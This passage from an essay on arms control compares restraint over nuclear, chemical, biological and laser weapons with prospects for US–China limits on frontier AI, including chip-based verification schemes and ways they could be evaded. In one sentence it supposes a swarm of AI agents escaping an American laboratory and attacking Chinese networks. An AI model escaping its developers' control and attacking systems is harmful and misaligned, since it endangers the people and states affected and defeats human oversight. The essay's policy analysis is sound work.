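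These results weaken the hope that public revulsion would stop a president, but they are weaker evidence of what presidents themselves would do. The experimenters told respondents exactly how well the strike would work, whereas Powell had to find out, and the respondents did not have to live with the consequences. Tannenwald's evidence is about leaders, who may well feel an inhibition that the public doesn't. But leaders usually had several reasons for the same decision, and historians can't easily tell which one was enough. Nuclear weapons have most likely stayed unused because revulsion, fear of the precedent and military doubts all discouraged their use.

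That restraint may not last if the military doubts fade. In August 2026 American officials previewed new guidance that would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The commander of American nuclear forces said the purpose was to deter others from using such weapons. The same review may put less emphasis on the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that has long driven arms races. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that neither America nor China can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, Hegseth had promised such dominance in the same department's AI strategy.

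### Countries that gave up the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so this was partly a warning about what would happen without one. Today nine countries have them. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that these countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Many others, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, have for decades had the industry and scientists to build their own.

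Most of these countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear materials. American pressure and protection were also a large part of why they held back. The United States threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to develop weapons in the 1970s, and its promise to defend its allies gave them less need for their own nuclear weapons. A realist can fairly call this an exercise of power, but it still contradicts premise 4, because these countries' decisions depended on what others did.

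Sweden had no such promise in writing. It was neutral and lay near the Soviet Union, and by the mid-1960s it could probably have built a bomb within a few years. Its armed forces had wanted about 100 of them to use against an invading army. But the bombs would have taken money from aircraft and tanks, many members of the governing Social Democratic party opposed them, and planners assumed that the United States would not let the Soviet Union take Sweden. The government signed the treaty in 1968. A SIPRI researcher told DW (2026) that Swedish and Finnish nuclear policy has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. Neither country is building a bomb, but both now belong to an alliance that relies on the nuclear weapons of other members.

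South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It had completed six when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. The white government had wanted them because it feared a Soviet-backed attack, but by 1989 Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bombs also made it harder for South Africa to end its international isolation. Many people suspect that de Klerk also did not want a black-majority government to inherit them. The weapons had lost most of their purpose, and no neighbour could have taken advantage of South Africa's disarmament by building its own.

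Argentina and Brazil are a better test, because each had reason to fear the other. Both had military governments and secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s, and both could enrich uranium by the late 1980s. Neither had definitely decided to build a bomb. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents began inviting each other to visit the secret plants. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor de Mello, threw a shovelful of lime into a shaft that the air force had dug for a nuclear test. The following year the two countries set up a joint agency, which still operates, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. This looks like the stag hunt described under premise 2, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it can be fairly sure that the other will.

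People who defend premise 4 instead cite Ukraine, which gave up its Soviet weapons before Russia invaded, and Libya. In 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, surrendered a nuclear programme in return for better relations with the West. Much of the equipment was still in crates, so Libya was years from a bomb. Eight years later rebels, helped by NATO aircraft, overthrew him and killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, but not North Korea, which has dozens.

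These cases show that a weak state can regret disarming, which is relevant to premise 2. They aren't evidence that its rivals would have built nuclear weapons whatever it did, since Russia and the United States already had thousands. But they do make future restraint harder, because a government that gives up a weapon has to believe that later leaders will keep the promises it received in return.

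### Poison gas

Premise 4 was correct about the use of poison gas in 1915. The major European powers had agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 the German army opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that this was legal because cylinders are not shells. Britain and France soon used gas too. By the end of the war gas had injured about a million people and killed perhaps 90,000, but it had not won the war for either side.

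Premise 4 was wrong about gas in the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas but not its possession, and all the main powers had large stocks by the start or end of the war. Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Yet the armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield, even when they faced defeat. The Nazis did use it to murder millions of people in extermination camps.

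Deterrence explains much of this restraint. German officials wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. In July 1944 Churchill asked for a cold-blooded study of drenching German cities with gas, and thought it absurd to bring morality into it. His military advisers replied that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. States did use gas against opponents that couldn't retaliate. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s.

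But the pattern has exceptions. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, yet the United States did not use gas, even though it was preparing for an invasion that it expected to be extremely bloody. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, conclude that deterrence alone does not explain the non-use of either chemical or nuclear weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price traced the norm back to the Hague agreement that Germany evaded. He argued that because diplomats had singled gas out before anyone had a workable gas weapon, it never became just another kind of ammunition. Any use needed a decision from the top, and many officers disliked gas and neglected to prepare for it. If he is right, the Hague ban helped bring about restraint in the Second World War even though it had failed in the First.

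The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned possession, with inspections that cover the civilian chemical industry as well as military sites. All but a few countries have joined. In 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any member had declared. But by then well-equipped armies had masks, protective suits and precise conventional weapons, so they were not giving up much.

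Syria had more use for gas, because it was fighting rebels and civilians who had no protection. In August 2013 its forces killed hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 1,400, with sarin in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened to attack, and under Russian pressure Syria joined the convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back. International investigators later concluded that the government had continued to use sarin and chlorine. American, British and French missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not bring down the government, which survived until December 2024.

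The norm against chemical weapons failed to protect Syrians, though it led their government to give up most of its stockpile. No other government took the attacks as permission to rearm with nerve agents. A ban can apparently survive some violations if the violator gains little that threatens other countries.

### Biological weapons

The strongest evidence for premise 4 comes from biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up completely, whatever other countries did, and destroy its stocks. The American programme was large and its field tests had worked, but his advisers thought a weapon that was slow to act and hard to control added little to a nuclear arsenal. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon's own view was that if anyone used germs on America, "we'll nuke 'em". Biological weapons were also cheap, so they might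 one day allow poor countries to threaten rich ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned development and possession everywhere but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed, became one of the treaty's three official custodians, and expanded its weapons programme. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat provided much of the cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

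For about twenty years, the United States held back while the Soviet Union did what premise 4 predicts. Some former Soviet officials say they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They may be sincere, but their account weakens the case for setting an example, because it means that even a genuine renunciation did not persuade the rival. Given this history, York's guess that the Russians would have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb despite American restraint looks reasonable.

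The Soviet Union never used these weapons on a battlefield, and they gave it no leverage over Washington, because a secret weapon can't intimidate anyone. The United States was not defenceless, because it still had its nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision turned out well for American security even though his main rival cheated on a massive scale. Premise 4 was true of this weapon, but the argument from power still failed because premise 3 was false. The outcome might have been much worse if the germs had escaped from a bigger city, or if the secret programme had produced something that the American nuclear arsenal could not deter.

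Diplomats spent most of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections for the convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft. It said the inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. It also said they would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons existed, but no army had yet deployed them widely. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the Pentagon had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that it cancelled shortly before the ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned by describing what it would be like for a country to have hundreds of young soldiers come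 home from a war blind.

More than 100 countries have joined the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, and nobody is known to have used these weapons on a large scale. Any country with a decent electronics industry could have cheated, but it would have gained little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Governments also made sure the ban allowed the lasers they cared about, which measure distance, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. The ban shows that states can agree to stop a weapon before it spreads, while nobody's budget or war plans depend on it. It is weak evidence that they would do the same for a weapon they expected to win wars.

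### Why checking is so hard

The American objection to biological inspections is an example of a general problem: inspectors who see enough to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains most failures to limit weapons. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, is inadequate because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

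Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it, and they get similar results when both can do both. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the watched state will keep its promise if

(*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *G* is what the state gains from the new weapon compared with being caught, *k* is the expense of the attempt, and *S* is everything the two sides save through the agreement. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the penalty, which is the loss of *S* multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, either because the weapon now exists or because monitoring caught the attempt.

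Suppose that *p* is 0.2, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If the weapon is worth 40, the temptation is 7, and monitoring has to catch at least 62.5 per cent of attempts. If it is worth only 20, the temptation is 3, and catching 12.5 per cent is enough, which satellites and spies might manage without inspectors.

Inspections can also reveal so much that the watching state will do better by attacking, or by building weapons that exploit what it has seen, than by keeping the agreement. If this happens once inspections can catch half of all attempts to cheat, no agreement on the more valuable weapon is possible, because that agreement requires catching 62.5 per cent. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether the other side was cheating, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon and however little they trusted each other.

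Iraq shows what can happen when states can't verify that a rival has stopped developing weapons. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the security service that had hidden the earlier programmes. That service also guarded Saddam's life, and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. He therefore had good reason to keep the inspectors out, but Washington took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

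The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which Strauss later cited in favour of the hydrogen bomb, avoided this problem. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were different because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed those forces' weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

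Better technology and cleverer rules have since made verification easier. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but agreed to limits in 1972, when satellites could count the silos. Medium-range missiles on trucks were harder to find. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet officers in its most secret factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead put permanent inspectors at one missile plant on each side. The Americans had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type without revealing the details of the others. The treaty eliminated the whole class of missiles and lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

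Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives a more pessimistic explanation. He thinks America wants stability and its rivals want to overturn it, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman would reply that good enough monitoring makes a rival's aims irrelevant, because the rival would be caught before it gained anything. The agreements of 1972 and 1987 support their view, since the Soviet Union was hardly content with American power in 1972. But a rival that badly wants to change the world has a larger *G*, so Trachtenberg is right that its aims make an agreement harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman's theory also does little to explain why states seem to comply with the ban on blinding lasers even though no one checks.

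### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. Working without inspectors, the department thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

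Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said it sounded like a good idea. On the day the treaty expired, however, he rejected the offer and asked for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead, according to *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026). *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) says that Washington never formally answered, which offended the Russians more than a refusal would have. Either way, the two largest nuclear arsenals are now without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

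Both sides would need time to exploit this. The Federation estimates that the United States could load bombs and cruise missiles onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and filling its 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. Russia has similar options. If both countries used all of them, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, and each would have hundreds more warheads aimed at it.

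The United States wants China included in the next treaty, but China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads and is on course for over 1,000 by 2030. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The three leaders also promised to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, one of which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

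The five original nuclear powers had already said in 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and they have held regular talks since 2010 without limiting any weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient" and urges all five to freeze the size of their forces. Lewis suggests a more modest step, in which the American, Russian and Chinese presidents each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. On the latest available figures the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 490, so none of them would have to dismantle anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. He admits that this would not limit warheads or stop China from catching up. It would give all three time to talk before they commit themselves to larger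 forces, which governments find very hard to cancel.

Russia says it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does. If so, the two countries are still holding back without a treaty, partly because each can see what the other is doing. That restraint is unlikely to last if China's arsenal keeps growing and the United States decides it must match both rivals at once.

### When restraint has lasted

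In nearly all these cases, the states that held back had some other way to protect themselves. The United States under Nixon had nuclear weapons, Sweden had a strong conventional army and a good chance of American help, and armies that gave up blinding lasers still had rifles. The great powers have never given up a weapon they thought decisive while a rival kept it. They have limited their nuclear arsenals but not abolished them. Premise 4 is therefore most believable when premise 3 is true of the weapon, or when governments think it is.

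States are also more likely to hold back when they can see a rival cheating in time to respond. Argentina and Brazil could inspect each other's nuclear plants, and battleships were easy to count. Biological weapons programs were much harder to observe, and the Soviet Union cheated for two decades. Inspection isn't always necessary, since the nuclear taboo and the ban on blinding lasers have held without it. But the use of a nuclear weapon would be obvious at once, and a secret store of blinding lasers would change very little.

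A simple limit also helps states hold back. Armies can argue about how much gas is too much, but everyone can tell the difference between some and none, and the same is true of nuclear explosions. Such limits seem easier to set before a weapon has factories, military units and supporters behind it. They hold better when each side has reason to fear the same weapon in return, as Germany and Britain did in 1944 and the Syrian government did not.

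Restraint can still end. Sweden's view of nuclear weapons changed when Russia invaded Ukraine, and the missile treaty of 1987 ended after 32 years. But an agreement can still be worth having if it ends slowly. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties, but the limits stayed in force for two more years, which gave Britain and the United States time to plan the ships they would need.

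## Premise 4 and AI: whether rivals can agree to limits

Nobody could have forced Britain, Japan and the United States to keep the naval treaties, yet for more than ten years they mostly did. Political scientists explain this kind of restraint by the fact that states have to keep dealing with each other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, described under premise 2, each state does better by building. Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), studied what happens when the same players meet many times. He ran a tournament between computer programs submitted by game theorists. The winner, Tit for Tat, was one of the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, so it retaliates immediately after a betrayal and cooperates again once its opponent does.

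The same reasoning works with the payoffs used earlier. A state gets 4 in any round in which it builds alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both build and 1 if it holds back alone. Suppose each state promises to hold back until the other builds, and to build in every round after that. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. An impatient government has a low *w*, and so does one that thinks there may not be a next round. Keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking it brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good if

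*w* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = ½

A state that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. So a state that cares about the next round at least half as much as this one should keep its word, even if it is entirely selfish and dislikes its rival. This result depends on quick detection. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheat collects 4 points twice, and *w*, the weight a state gives the next round relative to this one, has to be at least about 0.71.

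Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), used this logic to explain why governments join international institutions that lack the power to enforce their rules. Institutions define what counts as a violation, help to expose it quickly, and give a state that cheats more future dealings to lose. He and Axelrod did not claim that repetition guarantees cooperation. If two states each expect the other to build, both will build in every round, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

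### The realist replies

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco objected that states care about their rivals' gains as well as their own, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the gap between them matters. If *k* is 1, building alone is worth 7 to a state instead of 4, because it also values its 3-point lead. The promise then holds only if *w* is at least 0.8. An agreement that treats both sides equally can therefore fail because each is so tempted by the lead it would gain by cheating.

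The size of *k* depends on the relationship between the states. Denmark doesn't worry about Sweden's economic growth, for example. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter when a state could turn them into military force and use that force without unacceptable losses. That makes limits on AI hard to agree on, because Washington and Beijing both expect AI to strengthen their armed forces.

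Mearsheimer went further in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), arguing that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. Keohane and Lisa Martin replied that governments would hardly spend so much effort on institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer is probably right that no institution could hold back the United States or China if either were determined to win. But his argument is weaker when both governments would prefer a deal and lack only a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

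A race that one side could win for good is a bigger problem for Axelrod's theory, because a winner has no later rounds to fear. Suppose that a state that breaks its promise has a chance *q* of winning permanently before its rival can respond, and that a winner gets 4 in every round from then on. Keeping the promise then requires

*w* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*))

The minimum *w* is one half if *q* is zero, as before, and two-thirds if *q* is a quarter. If *q* is above one half, no amount of patience is enough. A government that believes premise 3 therefore has good reason to cheat and to expect its rival to cheat.

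But *q* is the chance of winning before the other side can react, which may be much smaller than the chance of winning eventually. Monitoring that gave each side several months' warning would lower *q*. Dividing a bargain into small steps, as Axelrod recommended, would also lower it, because each betrayal would gain little. And a government that doubts it could control what it built has less to gain from cheating.

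### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence the Chinese government has adopted the goal of racing to superintelligence, although American companies and officials often say China is doing so.

Chinese policy gives him some support. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 mostly aims to get factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, and sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Xi has also repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States promising.

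Chinese companies' chip purchases also fit this picture. A government in a great hurry would presumably want every advanced chip it could get. Yet AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the treasury secretary as seeing "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy under licence. Bessent said this was because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. That suggests China is preparing for a long competition in which Washington might cut off its supplies, rather than rushing to win a short one.

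On the other side, some Chinese companies openly share the American companies' goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. American companies got most of the way to today's frontier without a government programme, and Chinese ones might do the same. Governments can also change their minds quickly. Stalin gave the Soviet atomic bomb project a modest budget until Hiroshima, then made it an overriding priority within two weeks and had a bomb four years later.

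Public speeches prove little in either direction. Soviet diplomats praised the ban on biological weapons while Biopreparat was growing. The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but that its leaders have not, as far as outsiders can tell, ordered a crash programme to build superintelligence. This doesn't establish Premise 4, which says that China would build superintelligence even if the United States held back. Ó hÉigeartaigh can cast doubt on that premise without showing that China is harmless. But even if China isn't racing, it might refuse to sign any agreement that keeps it in second place.

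### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government's account of the meeting included this as a single sentence, without definitions or a way to check compliance. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva that May to discuss AI, but no regular talks followed.

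Trump and Xi revived the subject in 2026. In September, the two sides discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), is the same in substance but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

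The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to limit anything. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing would need to learn quickly that this was an accident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" but that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. The comparison is a modest one, because the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was a pair of teleprinters and limited no weapons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, sensibly argue that governments need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

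Bessent described more of the plan in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods and that either could alert the other directly about a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

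Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human. These are very different promises, since the last one would let an officer order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets.

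China's account of the meeting doesn't mention any such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

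The written part consists of the September announcements, which commit the two governments to talk and to set up a channel. The announcements are not a treaty and do not limit what either side may build. The evidence for the November military understanding is Bessent's description of a conversation. The two governments have held at least one session of the dialogue, during the September trade talks. Another was due in November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions it.

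Competition continued throughout, and in the week of the summit the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military understanding, and he may be right, since two states can compete and still agree to avoid accidents. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thought that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that bold joint action was very difficult because they valued AI as a means of competition.

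### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention they used to ban blinding lasers. They negotiated the laser ban in about a month of formal talks over two sessions. The talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty in more than a decade, largely because several major armies expect these weapons to be useful.

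The delegates have produced a working draft that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest, including by requiring human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to continue work on the subject, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A year later, the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution.

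The experts' group was to report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any member can stop the conference from opening treaty negotiations. Russia has long said that existing law is enough, and the United States has preferred nonbinding guidance.

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and evolve by itself beyond what its owners expect. No military would want such a weapon, so the ban would let China take credit for restraint without giving up anything it was likely to build.

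Supporters of a treaty could take their draft elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have reduced the use of both weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, several European countries have left the landmine treaty or begun to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers did not join would do little to reassure their rivals, but it might still create a norm that made buyers and soldiers more careful.

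Even if everyone signed, inspectors would have trouble checking compliance with the central rule. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. The understanding that Bessent described has the same problem, because an outsider can't easily see whether a human was involved in a decision.

### What inspectors would have to check

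Limits on frontier AI would be easier to check in one respect, because training the most capable models requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Most serious proposals therefore start with the chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴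 operations.

The coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would then track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. They would initially have to do this in person, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

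A rough calculation shows why the permitted number of chips is so low. An H100 used efficiently performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of sixteen would reach the monitored level in a week and the banned level in about two years. But a state that hid a hundred such clusters and could link them without losing much speed would reach the banned level in about a week, with roughly $50 million of chips. The scheme therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips, including those already smuggled.

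The limit would also weaken with time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well as training. Research is much harder to police, since a researcher can have a good idea without using any chips. They admit that technical progress could undermine their plan and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

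Software differs from missiles in more basic ways. A company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have another copy, whereas a missile cut up in front of them is gone. A thief can also take a copy of a model while the owner keeps the original. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that experts on each side can check for themselves. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant, for example, counted neutrons. Researchers have no comparable instrument that shows what an AI model can or will do. Methods for looking inside models are improving, but experts would not all accept the results as proof.

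Inspectors could therefore count chips fairly well but could not measure capabilities. That would be a serious weakness if the aim was to stop superintelligence entirely, but it matters less if each side mainly wants to know that the other isn't about to surprise it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines this more modest bargain, in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat compare data-centre records with lists of chips. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Cryptography might eventually let owners prove how they had used a chip without revealing what they were training.

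Daley accepts that this bargain of mutual warning appeals only to states that expect to keep trading small leads. If the leading state thinks it can soon pull ahead permanently, it gains nothing from warning its rival, and the rival can guess this. The theory of repeated games leads to the same conclusion.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley draws his main example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air from far away but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted teams to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

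No seismologist had calculated either the Soviet figure of three inspections or the American figure of seven. Khrushchev thought inspections were a cover for spying and believed, apparently because of something an American negotiator had said, that the Americans would accept three. President Kennedy needed a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate would accept, and many senators thought even seven was too few. The two governments also disagreed about how the inspections would work, so agreeing on five might not have saved the ban. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Both went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground. Negotiators did not finish a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

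An undetected test or two would not have let either side win a nuclear war. The governments were arguing about how much doubt to accept, and their domestic opponents could always demand less. Better seismology would have reduced the doubt without ending that argument. Daley thinks AI will make the problem worse, because improvements in verification can cancel each other out. If AI gets better at finding evidence of cheating in a data centre's records, it also gets better at extracting commercial and military secrets from them. The inspected country then wants to share fewer records, which increases doubt again.

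The 1963 treaty, a partial agreement, ended most of the fallout that was getting into children's milk, but it didn't slow the arms race much because both countries moved their tests underground, which the treaty allowed. An agreement on very large training runs might similarly push developers towards smaller runs, secret algorithms or heavier use of the models they already have. Such an agreement would probably still be worth having if the largest runs are the most dangerous, as many researchers believe.

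### Slowing down alone

If rivals cannot reach an agreement, one of them could limit itself first. American AI companies face the same problem as the two governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that researchers at several companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown, while roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

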